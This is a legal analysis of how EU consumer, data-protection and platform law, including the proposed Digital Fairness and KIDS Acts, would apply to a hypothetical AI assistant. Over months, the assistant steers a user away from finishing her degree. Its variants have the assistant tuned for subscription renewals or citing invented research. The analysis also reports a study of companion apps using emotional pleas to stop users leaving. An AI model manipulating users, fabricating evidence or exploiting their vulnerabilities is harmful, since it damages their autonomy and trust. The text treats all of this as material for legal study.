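Article 25's exclusion for practices covered by consumer law has an odd effect on the COMMERCIAL variant. Recital 67's examples of dark patterns include exploitative design that steers users towards actions that benefit the provider, and tuning an assistant to raise renewals fits that description well. But consumer law covers steering consumers towards renewing a subscription, so the exclusion would probably apply. The base version, in which the company had no commercial reason for the leaning, is more likely to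 stay within Article 25. The exclusion has limits, since the Commission applied Article 25 to X even though X was selling the checkmarks. The people the Commission considered deceived included everyone who saw the badge, whether or not they bought anything.

The exclusion for data protection is harder to apply to an assistant with a memory, because such an assistant processes personal data in almost every reply. If processing personal data were enough to trigger the exclusion, Article 25 would hardly apply to personalised services. It seems more sensible to exclude only practices that affect people's control over their data, such as a consent screen that hides the button for refusing. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025* (2025) explain how the Digital Services Act and the GDPR interact, including on interface design, but only a court can settle the question.

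#### Fairness under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to the company whether or not it runs a platform. Article 5(1)(a) requires it to process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. Regulators generally understand fairness to mean that a company must not use people's data in ways that are unjustifiably harmful, discriminatory, unexpected or misleading. The assistant's note that the degree causes the user stress is personal data. She would expect the assistant to remember what she said, but perhaps not to use it month after month to talk her out of something she had asked for help with. The note may also be inaccurate by the eighth month, since the assistant's own replies helped produce the stress it records. If she has depression, notes about it are health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

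The principle does not require significant harm or a distorted decision, and the user has a right to see her data and have errors corrected. It therefore helps against the part of the influence that depends on the notes. But an assistant with no memory could favor the same values in every conversation, and fairness in handling stored data would do little about that. Regulators would also be wary of treating a rule about data as a general rule about good advice.

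### The risks that the largest services must assess

Articles 34 and 35 address systemic risks more than harm to any one user. Article 34 requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks that arise from their design, algorithms and use, including risks to fundamental rights and to minors, and "serious negative consequences" for people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, which can include changing an interface or an algorithm.

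#### Addictive design and "rabbit holes"

The Commission appears to have relied on these duties, rather than on Article 25, in its recent cases about the gradual effects of social media. On 6 February 2026 it issued preliminary findings against TikTok for addictive design. It said TikTok needed to change its basic design, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time and introducing effective breaks. The Commission named no articles in its press release, but Verfassungsblog (2026) linked the alleged breach to Articles 34 and 35 and to Article 28, which protects minors. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Euronews, 2026).

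The Commission reached similar preliminary findings against Meta on 10 July 2026, after opening proceedings in May 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta had not properly assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations affected users' well-being, and users could easily dismiss its tools for limiting their time. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommendations less focused on engagement. *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a commentary in Verfassungsblog, called the legal basis contestable.

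A second finding against TikTok, on 6 November 2026, is closer to the test case. The more someone watches videos of a certain kind, the more of them TikTok recommends. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes the danger of these "rabbit holes" when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called this EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The Commission is also investigating whether Facebook and Instagram have similar effects on minors.

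None of these findings is final. The companies can inspect the evidence and reply, and the Commission can then close a case or impose a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission also opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommendations on 26 January 2026, and in November it still listed the investigation without a result.

#### Applying the duties to an assistant

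The assistant's notes work somewhat like TikTok's feed. The user talks about stress, the assistant gives her more replies about stress, and she comes to see more of her life in terms of stress. But the Commission's cases are about compulsive use and damage to mental health, and the user in the base version is calmer than before, so a company could fairly deny that she has suffered serious negative consequences for her well-being.

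Article 34 could still matter to her, because it requires a company to look for risks before anyone has proved harm. A proper risk assessment might have found the leaning in the base version, and the company could then have remedied it with something like OPEN. The duty also takes account of scale. If one in a hundred of ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users asked it for advice on how to live, a consistent leaning would affect about 1.6 million people. Slight losses to that many people would not add up to significant harm under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, but they might be a systemic risk under Article 34.

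It is not yet clear whether OpenAI's assessment must cover such conversations, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as one of the "related systems" that Article 34 includes. They add that even if this argument fails, the article allows some scrutiny of how the underlying model selects and ranks information. Such scrutiny would be more useful for a user who asked ChatGPT to search for research on returning to university than for one who only asked what it thought she should do. The provider of an assistant that the Commission has not designated has no duty under Article 34 to look for a leaning.

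## Commercial practices and consumers' decisions in current EU law

EU consumer law binds the company in the test case whether or not it runs an online platform. The main instrument is the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), which stays in force while lawmakers consider replacing it. The proposed replacement, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), calls the Directive a "general safety net" and notes that it predates the attention economy.

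An authority relying on the Directive does not have to prove that the user is worse off, which was the main obstacle under the AI Act, but it must connect the company's conduct to a decision about a product.

### The steps of the test

A court or authority asks three questions:

1. Is there a commercial practice, meaning conduct by a trader "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product"?
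2. Is the practice misleading, aggressive or contrary to professional diligence?
3. Is it likely to make the average consumer take a transactional decision that he or she would not have taken otherwise?

An annex lists practices that are always unfair, so the third question doesn't apply to them. None of its entries describes one-sided advice about how to live.

A trader can mislead by giving false information or by presenting accurate information deceptively, but only on certain subjects, including the product's main characteristics, its price and the trader's motives. A trader can also mislead by leaving out information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or by failing to disclose a commercial intent that is not clear from the context.

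A practice is aggressive if it significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice about the product through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means "exploiting a position of power in relation to the consumer" to apply pressure, even without force or the threat of it, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision.

Professional diligence is the skill and care that a consumer can reasonably expect of a trader, in line with honest market practice or good faith. An authority needs to rely on a breach of this standard only if the practice is neither misleading nor aggressive. It must then also show material distortion, a test that the AI Act later adopted in nearly the same words. It is unclear what honest market practice means for a company whose product advises people on their lives. The Directive's preamble allows a sector's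 mandatory rules to serve as evidence of diligence, so the AI Act's bans may help to set the standard.

A likely effect on decisions is enough for all three grounds. Under Article 11, courts and authorities can order a trader to stop without proof of loss, intention or negligence, so the dispute over whether a trained habit can be "purposefully" manipulative does not arise here. However, the Directive protects consumers' economic interests, and according to its preamble, some practices affect consumers too little to matter.

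### How far "transactional decision" extends

A transactional decision is any decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right relating to it. Deciding not to act also counts, so choosing to let a subscription renew would qualify.

In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), an Italian supermarket had advertised a laptop at a reduced price, but a customer who went to buy one found that the shop did not have it. The Court of Justice held that a transactional decision also includes decisions directly related to a purchase, "in particular the decision to enter the shop". A practice can therefore be unlawful because it brings people into the shop, even if they buy nothing.

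The European Commission's (2021) guidance on the Directive goes further and includes the decision to continue using a service, for example by scrolling through a feed. The guidance is not binding, but this reading fits the Directive's wording well where the user pays, because a subscriber who opens or continues a chat is exercising a contractual right in relation to the product.

Withdrawing from a university is harder to include, because the Directive's general prohibition concerns economic behaviour "with regard to the product", which most naturally means the product that the trader is promoting or supplying. Here that product is the company's assistant. An authority might still argue that a university place is a service, and that giving it up is a decision not to keep a product. That argument would not extend to the user's friendships, which are not products.

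### Average and vulnerable consumers

The Directive normally judges a practice by its effect on the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Because this is a legal standard rather than a statistical average, a court can decide how such a person would typically react without commissioning a survey.

Critics have long objected that real people are less careful than the average consumer the law assumes. The Court of Justice addressed this objection in *Compass Banca* in November 2024, a case about an Italian bank that offered loan applicants an unrelated insurance policy at the same time as the loan. The Italian competition authority found that customers widely took the two for a single, inseparable offer, and it fined the bank €4.7 million (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025, *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*). On appeal, an Italian court asked the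 Court of Justice whether the definition of the average consumer should reflect research on bounded rationality, which finds that people rely on mental shortcuts and make predictable mistakes.

The Court kept the standard but accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions. But as Hinrichs and De Hert explain, it must be "duly established" that the practice materially distorts behaviour in the particular situation, and a risk of bias is not enough. They consider this a high threshold. IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary of the ruling, adds that presenting the two offers together was not in itself pressure, even if it was likely to create a bias. After this ruling, the company in the test case could not just reply that a sensible adult would have noticed the leaning, and an authority could not win just by showing that people tend to trust soothing advice. Jakubek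 (2026), a thesis on the design of online choices, finds the Court's recent consumer law rulings consequential but ambiguous.

A separate standard protects consumers who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If a practice is likely to distort the decisions only of a clearly identifiable group of such consumers, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this, the court assesses the practice from the perspective of the average member of that group. The list of vulnerabilities is wider than the AI Act's in one respect, because it includes credulity, which is a personality trait, and lawmakers left personality traits out of that Act.

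Both users in the VULNERABLE variant could benefit. A 15-year-old is covered because of her age, and depression can count as a mental infirmity even if it doesn't meet the AI Act's definition of a disability. The law firm Wiggin (2022) reports that the Commission's guidance treats vulnerability as "dynamic and situational", which might help someone going through a bad year.

#### A standard for an assistant that adapts to one person

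The average-consumer standard suits a leaflet, which is the same for every reader, but an assistant with a memory writes something different for each user. The Commission's 2021 guidance allows a court to assess a highly personalised practice from the perspective of the single person it targeted. The Court of Justice has also accepted that a practice can affect only one consumer. It did so in *UPC Magyarország* (2015), where a cable company misled a customer by giving him the wrong end date for the period his bill covered.

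A company could object that it cannot foresee how each of a million users will react, and that a common standard exists partly to make the law predictable. The objection has some force, but how much depends on which conduct the authority challenges. If the company tuned the assistant for all subscribers, as in COMMERCIAL, a court can assess the likely effect on an average subscriber. If the complaint is about replies that draw on notes about this user's stress, it makes more sense to assess the likely effect on a person about whom the assistant holds similar notes. The company can test for that effect in advance by giving the assistant invented user histories.

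The vulnerable-consumer standard does not fill this gap, because it is designed for people who are already susceptible. Hinrichs and De Hert cite scholars who argue that digital services can amplify vulnerabilities or even create them. In the test case, the assistant's notes and soothing replies may have amplified or created the user's vulnerability.

### The COMMERCIAL variant

Tuning replies to raise renewals and time spent in the app is directly connected with selling subscriptions. Renewing and staying in the chat are both decisions about the product. The remaining questions are whether the practice is unfair and whether it was likely to change those decisions.

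Hidden commercial intent is the most promising ground. The user does not know that the company's aim of securing renewals has shaped what the assistant tells her about her thesis, even if, as the company could argue, everyone knows that a subscription business wants renewals. If a careers adviser earned a commission whenever clients booked another session, most clients would want to know before acting on the advice.

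Undue influence would be harder to show. The company arguably holds a position of power, since the user has confided in its assistant for eight months and relies on what it tells her. But the company would also have to apply pressure, and telling someone she can relax is not pressure in any ordinary sense. The case is stronger if she has depression, because courts must consider under Article 9 whether the trader knowingly exploited a circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A court would then have to decide whether the company knows something that is recorded only in its assistant's notes.

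The company's own figures could be the best evidence that soothing replies affect renewals. Suppose 94 per cent of subscribers who receive soothing replies renew each month, compared with 90 per cent of similar subscribers who receive balanced ones. After eight renewals, about 61 of every 100 people in the first group would still be subscribed, but only 43 in the second. The tuning would have kept 18 subscribers who would otherwise have left, which is a real effect on decisions. But the other 82 would have done the same with balanced replies, so the company could deny that the average consumer was affected, and a court could decide either way.

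A company selling an AI assistant could also argue that people renew because they like the replies, as they do with any good product. The Directive's preamble protects ordinary marketing that influences consumers without impairing their ability to make an informed decision. A streaming service does nothing wrong by commissioning more of the comedies its viewers enjoy. The comparison is weaker for an assistant that gives advice, because the user may mistake a reply chosen to keep her subscribed for a judgement about what would be good for her.

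An authority has a reasonable case here, and a much better one than under the AI Act. But the unlawful effect would be on her decisions to renew, and the change in her values would matter only insofar as it helped explain why she kept paying.

### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied a blunter way of keeping people in a chat. They first examined six popular companion apps, with an OpenAI model playing the user. The simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and two of the researchers classified the apps' replies, 200 from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies contained an emotional tactic, from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none.

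The researchers then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 people. Each participant talked with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and sent a scripted goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral farewell or one of the tactics. The participant could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of the replies in an imagined exchange and rated how much it would make them want to stop using the app.

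| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hinting at something still to tell | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Acting out physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleading not to be left | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

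All five tactics kept people in the chat for longer. The hint worked by arousing curiosity. Anger also led people to write more, often to protest, but enjoyment explained none of the effect. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The hint also made people no keener to quit than a neutral farewell did, so a company that used it might lose few customers. Awareness may be a defence. The HBS AI Institute (2026), announcing a talk by De Freitas, reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the chat when they perceive an intent to manipulate.

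Some of these replies fit the Directive's idea of an aggressive practice better than anything in the test case. Article 9 lists timing and persistence among the relevant factors, and these appeals come just as the user tries to leave. The annex also bans traders from telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless the consumer buys. One reply in the study, "I exist solely for you, remember?", is a similar appeal, although it asks the user to stay rather than to buy.

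The experiment also provides the kind of evidence that *Compass Banca* seems to require, since it compares similar conversations with and without the tactic. However, a court might consider the effect negligible, because the most successful tactic added only about 82 seconds to a single conversation. The researchers also did not measure purchases or renewals.

The result does not carry over easily to COMMERCIAL. De Freitas and colleagues measured enjoyment to check whether the tactics were manipulative, reasoning that people who stay because they enjoy themselves get something of value. The user in COMMERCIAL probably does enjoy the soothing replies, so by that measure the assistant would look harmless. But the Directive does not include this measure, and a consumer can enjoy a service while lacking information she needs to decide whether to keep paying for it.

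### Whether the conversation is itself the product

In the base version, the company does not use the advice to sell anything, so an authority would have to argue that the conversation is what the company supplies and that each reply is therefore conduct directly connected with supply.

The Directive's text gives this argument some support. The current version expressly includes digital services in its definition of a product, and it covers practices before, during and after a transaction. The definition of a commercial practice begins with "any act, omission, course of conduct or representation". In *UPC Magyarország*, the misleading statement was an answer to an existing customer's question.

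But that answer was about the cable service and the customer's bill. If everything a company supplied were a commercial practice, every page of a published novel would be one too, and consumer authorities would review the contents of books. The preamble limits the Directive to practices "directly related to influencing consumers' transactional decisions", and advice about a thesis does not obviously fit that description. A court would probably treat only replies about the service itself as commercial practices, as suggested for the Digital Services Act.

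The FALSE CLAIM variant raises a related problem. False information is misleading under Article 6 only if it concerns one of the listed subjects, nearly all of which relate to the product, the trader or the sale. Invented research on graduates' satisfaction does not clearly concern any of them.

An authority could avoid these difficulties by focusing on what the company told subscribers about the assistant. A consistent leaning in the assistant's advice is arguably one of the product's main characteristics or risks, and a consumer might need to know about it when deciding whether to subscribe or renew. Although the company did not know about the leaning, an order to stop requires neither intention nor negligence, and the company could have discovered the leaning by testing its own product. This is the most plausible use of the Directive in the base version, but in OPEN the company has already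 made the disclosure.

### The Italian cases on hallucinations

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, has taken a similar approach to invented facts. It suspected that the Chinese company DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and NOVA AI, a service that gives access to several chatbots, had not adequately warned users that their chatbots could produce inaccurate or invented information. The AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) announced that it had closed all three investigations without finding an infringement, after the companies made binding commitments. A company that breaks its commitments risks a fine of up to €10 million, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026).

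According to a document from AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, the case against DeepSeek treated the choice to use DeepSeek instead of a competitor as a transactional decision, even though its chatbot was free. AGCM (2025) concluded in its decision that DeepSeek's commitments would let consumers make an informed choice about "whether, when and how" to use the service. That wording is close to the Commission's view that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision.

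The two Italian regulators disagreed about which law applied. AGCOM considered the chatbots a kind of search engine under the Digital Services Act, which it enforces in Italy. AGCM replied that chatbots often answer without searching, as when a user asks DeepSeek how it is and receives a friendly reply. In its decision on Mistral, AGCM (2026) added that the Digital Services Act leaves consumer law intact in any case. Consumer law could therefore apply to the test case even if a later ruling brought assistants under that Act.

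These cases concerned warnings about a product's reliability. The AGCM did not treat any particular false answer as an unfair practice, and it did not examine whether the chatbots influenced how people live. Because the AGCM made no finding of infringement, the decisions are also weak precedents. The European Law Institute's *ELI Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation on Digital Fairness* argues that uncertainty about which manipulative designs the Directive covers discourages enforcement, and settlements like these do little to reduce that uncertainty.

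DeepSeek agreed to display a permanent notice in Italian telling users to check its answers, and to add a warning to answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Such notices might help the user in FALSE CLAIM, who could look for the research and fail to find it, but in the base version she could check every answer and find nothing wrong. Krook points to evidence that labels identifying a system as AI can increase users' trust in it.

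## The Digital Fairness Act and KIDS Act proposals

The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November 2026 as COM(2026) 1100, would resolve some of these uncertainties. It would replace the 2005 Directive but keep its tests for unfair practices. It would also add more specific duties, and breaching any of them would be unfair in itself. As of early December, Parliament and Council had not taken positions.

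The European Commission's explanatory memorandum says that digital practices endanger consumers' economic interests and their "mental and physical wellbeing". It relies on an evaluation that found that existing consumer law is still necessary but has gaps and legal uncertainties. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission estimates its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, including the value of lost time. That figure would include a change in someone's view of what makes a good life only if the person also lost money or time as a result.

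The Commission's proposed rules cover only practices that "qualify as B2C [business-to-consumer] commercial practices". The proposal therefore leaves open whether advice about a thesis is a commercial practice, the question that caused the most trouble under the Directive.

### Continued use as a decision

Article 3(3) would state in law that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. At present this appears only in the Commission's non-binding 2021 guidance. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the change as one of several that turn accepted interpretations into clear rules.

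In the test case, the law would then recognise a decision in each of the roughly 85 conversations, not only in the eight renewals. This would also help users of free assistants, who have no renewals to point to. The COMMERCIAL variant would change most, because the company tuned its assistant partly to increase time in the app. If the tuning lengthened the average conversation from 20 minutes to 23, the user would have spent an extra four and a quarter hours in the app over 85 conversations. A court might not consider that a material effect, but an authority could measure it from the company's logs.

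Her withdrawal from the university would remain outside the definition, since leaving a degree is not a way of using the assistant.

### The new test for vulnerable consumers

Article 5(3) of the proposal would leave age and credulity on the Directive's list of vulnerabilities, replace infirmity with disability, and add any "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog traces the quoted phrase to the Directive's rules on aggressive practices.

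Critics disagree about whether this is an improvement. Sibony and colleagues approve of it because it recognises that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances, not only from belonging to a category. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects that being vulnerable would no longer be enough. She points out that exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can change how a person responds to commercial pressure. Both have a point, because the new list is longer, but the 2021 guidance already treats vulnerability as situational, and a court that now relies on that guidance might in future require a grave circumstance.

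The 15-year-old in the VULNERABLE variant would keep her protection because of her age. The adult with depression might lose some protection. If her depression did not amount to a disability, an authority would have to show that it was grave enough to impair her judgement, which would be easier for a severe episode than for a mild one. A recently bereaved user would probably gain protection, because a death in the family is plainly a misfortune, whereas the AI Act's ban does not list grief. Few courts would call the unfinished thesis or distant friends of the user in the base version a grave circumstance.

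Article 12 would also ban using health data to target advertising, so the company could not use a note about the user's depression to choose adverts for her. It would not stop the company from using the same note to shape its advice. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include that ban.

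### Whether Article 10 bans manipulation as such

Article 10(1) would forbid traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces "in a manner that is likely ..." or is "likely to otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but Article 10 is not limited to platforms, so the company in the test case could no longer rely on the chat being private.

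The text leaves it unclear whether the words "economic behaviour" also limit the ban on manipulation, and two journalists' summaries differ on this point. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* (Dolejš), an article in the Czech trade press, describes a ban on interfaces that deceive consumers or manipulate their economic behaviour. *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* (Meineck, 2026), an analysis for the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes a general ban on designs that can deceive or manipulate consumers, and mentions no economic limit.

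If Article 10 bans manipulation as such, an authority could treat the way the assistant changed the user's values as the violation. If it bans only the manipulation of economic behaviour, the authority would have to show a likely effect on what she buys, pays for or keeps using. Her idea of a good life may affect what she buys, but it is not itself economic behaviour, so the change in her values would at most help to explain that effect.

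The table compares the two readings. It assumes a court would treat the assistant's replies as part of an interface and as a commercial practice. The company would dispute both points.

| Version | If Article 10 bans manipulation as such | If it bans only manipulation of economic behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Possibly a breach, if undisclosed one-sided advice is manipulation | A breach only if the leaning was likely to keep her paying or chatting |
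| OPEN | Probably no breach | Probably no breach |
| FALSE CLAIM | Probably a breach, because the invented research is likely to deceive her | A breach only if the research was likely to affect her use of the assistant |
| COMMERCIAL | Probably a breach | Probably a breach, because the company tuned the replies to affect renewals and time spent |
| VULNERABLE | As in the base version, but easier to establish | As in the base version, but easier to establish |

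The narrower reading seems more likely to prevail. The word "otherwise" suggests that deceiving and manipulating are themselves ways of distorting economic behaviour. The Commission also modelled the provision on Article 25, but replaced that article's "free and informed decisions" with economic behaviour. However, the drafters could easily have put "economic" in the first half of the sentence and did not, which supports the broader reading. Parliament and Council could settle the matter by moving or deleting a few words.

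Even on the broader reading, an authority would face the same objection as under Article 25, that advice is content rather than interface design. It might again have a stronger case if it challenged the memory function or the undisclosed leaning.

For an assistant inside a social network, it may also be unclear which law applies. Article 25(2) of the Digital Services Act excludes practices covered by the 2005 Directive, and the Commission proposes to replace references to the Directive with references to the new regulation. But Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, a collection of German researchers' reactions, report that the Digital Services Act is meant to prevail where it overlaps with the new regulation. Each law could therefore exclude the same manipulative design because the other covers it. A court would be unlikely to accept that neither applied, but Domínguez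 de Olazábal is right to ask for clarification before the text becomes law.

### The ten blacklisted dark patterns

According to Dolejš, the annex would list 62 practices that are unfair in all circumstances, ten of them dark patterns. They include giving a false impression of scarcity, presenting the refusal of an offer as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option seem like the only one. Domínguez de Olazábal adds fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. She welcomes the list because authorities have had to prove unfairness through complex assessments, with poor results.

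Nothing in the base version is on the list. The closest listed practice is presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, which makes people feel bad about what they want. The remark that people at ease with themselves don't need a certificate does the same to someone who wants to finish her degree. But the listed practice concerns a trader's offer, and leaving university is not something the company offers. The practice would be more relevant if she tried to cancel her subscription and the assistant told her she would be throwing away the calm she had found.

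Companion apps that plead with users who try to leave are a harder case. Leaving a chat would count as a decision about the service, so an app that pleaded every evening might be repeatedly trying to reverse the user's decision. A single plea probably would not qualify.

Article 10(3) would let the Commission add patterns by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers from the legislature. Sibony and colleagues support this and would extend the power to the rest of the blacklist. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute about the power's limits, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law to the legislature. One-sided advice would be a poor candidate for the list in any case. An authority can recognise a fake notification by looking at it, but it would have to read many other replies to tell whether a reply about a thesis reflects a consistent leaning.

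### Addictive design and the off switch

*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act concerns features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for daily use and "certain AI interactions". A Chinese news report on the leaked draft (东方财富网, *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀*, 2026) describes the AI features as systems that simulate interpersonal relationships to prolong interaction.

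For the most part, companies would have to let users switch such features off. In early 2025, the Commission was considering going further, including by disabling them by default. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes Maria-Myrto Kanellopoulou, who heads the Commission's consumer law unit, as calling it "a real possibility" at the time to turn addictive features off. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the impact assessment rejected disabling them by default for everyone, partly out of concern for business models and for consumers' experience of the services.

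She finds that reasoning hard to accept, and notes that 58 per cent of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted these features to be opt-in. She and Meineck both fear that the controls will become as tiresome as cookie banners. Busch, a professor of European business law, counts the off switch among the proposal's strengths.

Other critics think the Commission has gone too far. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, calls addictive design a "made-up category". ITIF (2026) argues that no clinical evidence shows that these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use might equally describe books and television. This is a fair objection to the word "addictive" but a weaker one to an off switch, because consumers can want control over a feature without having a diagnosable disorder.

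Article 17 would probably not apply to the base version, because the assistant does not pose as a friend and two or three conversations a week are not excessive. The COMMERCIAL version comes closer to being covered, because the company wants her to stay in the app, but soothing her does not amount to simulating a relationship with her.

If Article 17 did apply, the company could add a setting that replaces soothing replies with balanced ones. But by the eighth month the user likes the soothing replies and agrees with them, so she has little reason to turn it on. If balanced replies had been the default, she would have had to choose the soothing ones in the first month, when she still wanted to finish her degree. The Commission's choice between an off switch and a protective default may therefore matter even more for value change than for time spent online, because a user who scrolls for too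 long often knows it and wishes she could stop.

Domínguez de Olazábal also asks whether a feature that users can turn off could still be unlawful under Article 10. If it couldn't, a company could defend a manipulative design by pointing to a setting that few people use. Article 29 would forbid conduct that undermines compliance with the new duties, which should at least stop a company from hiding the setting.

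### Agents that shop and assistants that advise

The proposal's most detailed rules on AI are in Articles 26 and 27. They concern an "automated system", which Article 3 defines as software that can act and make decisions with legal effects for its user, including concluding contracts, without needing a human to intervene. The law firm William Fry explains the rules in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). On first use, the consumer would have to choose one of three settings:

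- she confirms every contract that the agent proposes;
- she confirms only those that meet criteria she has set, such as a price limit;
- the agent concludes contracts without asking her.

The consumer could change her choice at any time. Whatever she chose, the agent would have to disclose any payment its provider receives for proposing a contract, or any conflict of interest involving the merchant, and then get her confirmation. William Fry calls this a duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to put the person it acts for first. Article 27 would relax some duties to provide information where software acts on both sides of a transaction.

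These rules do not affect an assistant that only gives advice, because advice has no legal effect. Drawing the line there is also practical, because a contract has a price, another party and a moment when it becomes binding, and the law can require the agent to stop and ask at that moment. The user came to value calm over accomplishment between the first month and the eighth, with no such moment along the way.

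Many general-purpose assistants can make purchases, and the company in the test case might well add that function. The duties would then apply when the assistant proposed a contract. If it recommended a paid meditation course and the company earned a commission, it would have to disclose the commission and ask for her confirmation. It would have no such duty when, to encourage renewals, it told her in the same conversation that a life can be complete without a certificate.

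Even if the assistant could submit the withdrawal form for her, requiring her to confirm would not help much. Confirmation protects people from an agent that does something they don't want, but in the eighth month she wants to withdraw, so she would confirm.

### The KIDS Act and chatbots for minors

Negreiro and Anaç (2026) found in a May survey for the European Parliament's research service that the EU had no legal framework specifically for AI companions. The KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September, would create one for minors. Its age limits apply to social media and include a ban on accounts for children under 13 (LaCasse, *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*). The rules relevant to the test case are in Article 14, which covers AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can access.

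*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes the main proposed duties. Providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a system could not use information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it. Providers would have to assess risks before release and, unless they are small businesses, keep monitoring them afterwards. A social network or game with a chatbot could not activate it automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

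The limit on memory would make the greatest difference to the 15-year-old user, because the assistant could not carry its note about her stress into later conversations. It would then be less likely to treat her ambition as a problem before she had mentioned it. Recital 32 gives a similar reason for the rule, that lasting memory can reinforce harmful patterns of interaction.

The leaning would remain, because it comes from the assistant's training rather than its memory. Roeingh notes that Article 14 does not expressly address training, although training can produce the agreeable, human-like manner that makes a chatbot feel like a friend. The words "by default" also suggest that someone could switch the memory back on.

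Emotional dependence also differs from a change in values. A girl could come to think that school qualifications don't matter without feeling attached to the assistant, or she could become attached to one that constantly urged her to study. According to Euractiv, Commissioner Virkkunen justified the rules by the risk of emotional dependence, and Article 14 is directed at that risk. The duty to assess risks would be more useful to an authority concerned about the girl's values, if the company tested long series of conversations as well as single replies.

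Roeingh doubts that providers could predict when attachment becomes dependence, partly because the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. The memory rule can also cause a chatbot to miss a warning sign from the night before. The safety exception addresses this, but a company would have to retain sensitive information to know when the exception applied.

The adult user would gain little. If the assistant is also open to minors, the company might drop relationship-like features for everyone because that is simpler than running two versions. But the memory limit protects only minors, and the Digital Fairness Act contains no equivalent for adults with depression. Meineck finds a similar gap elsewhere in that proposal, which would protect vulnerable adults from harmful personalised prices but not from loot boxes, the randomised rewards that players pay for in video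 games.

### Fines and dates

The change from a directive to a regulation is partly meant to let the Commission enforce the rules itself, which it can do only if they apply directly. Under the Digital Fairness Act and a companion proposal on cooperation between consumer authorities, the Commission could investigate infringements that affect much of the EU and fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. In coordinated cross-border cases, national authorities would need to be able to impose maximum fines of at least 4 per cent of turnover in the member states concerned, or at least €2 million where turnover is unknown. For a company with a turnover of €500 million worldwide and €100 million in those states, the Commission's maximum would be €30 million, while the national maximum could be as low as €4 million.

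The Digital Fairness Act is planned to apply twelve months after it enters into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers that short for a law that would require so many businesses to redesign their interfaces. Busch and colleagues say the Act should be fully binding by 2030 at the latest. Until it applies, the 2005 Directive remains the law for conversations like those in the test case.

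## Consumer law and companion-chatbot laws outside the EU

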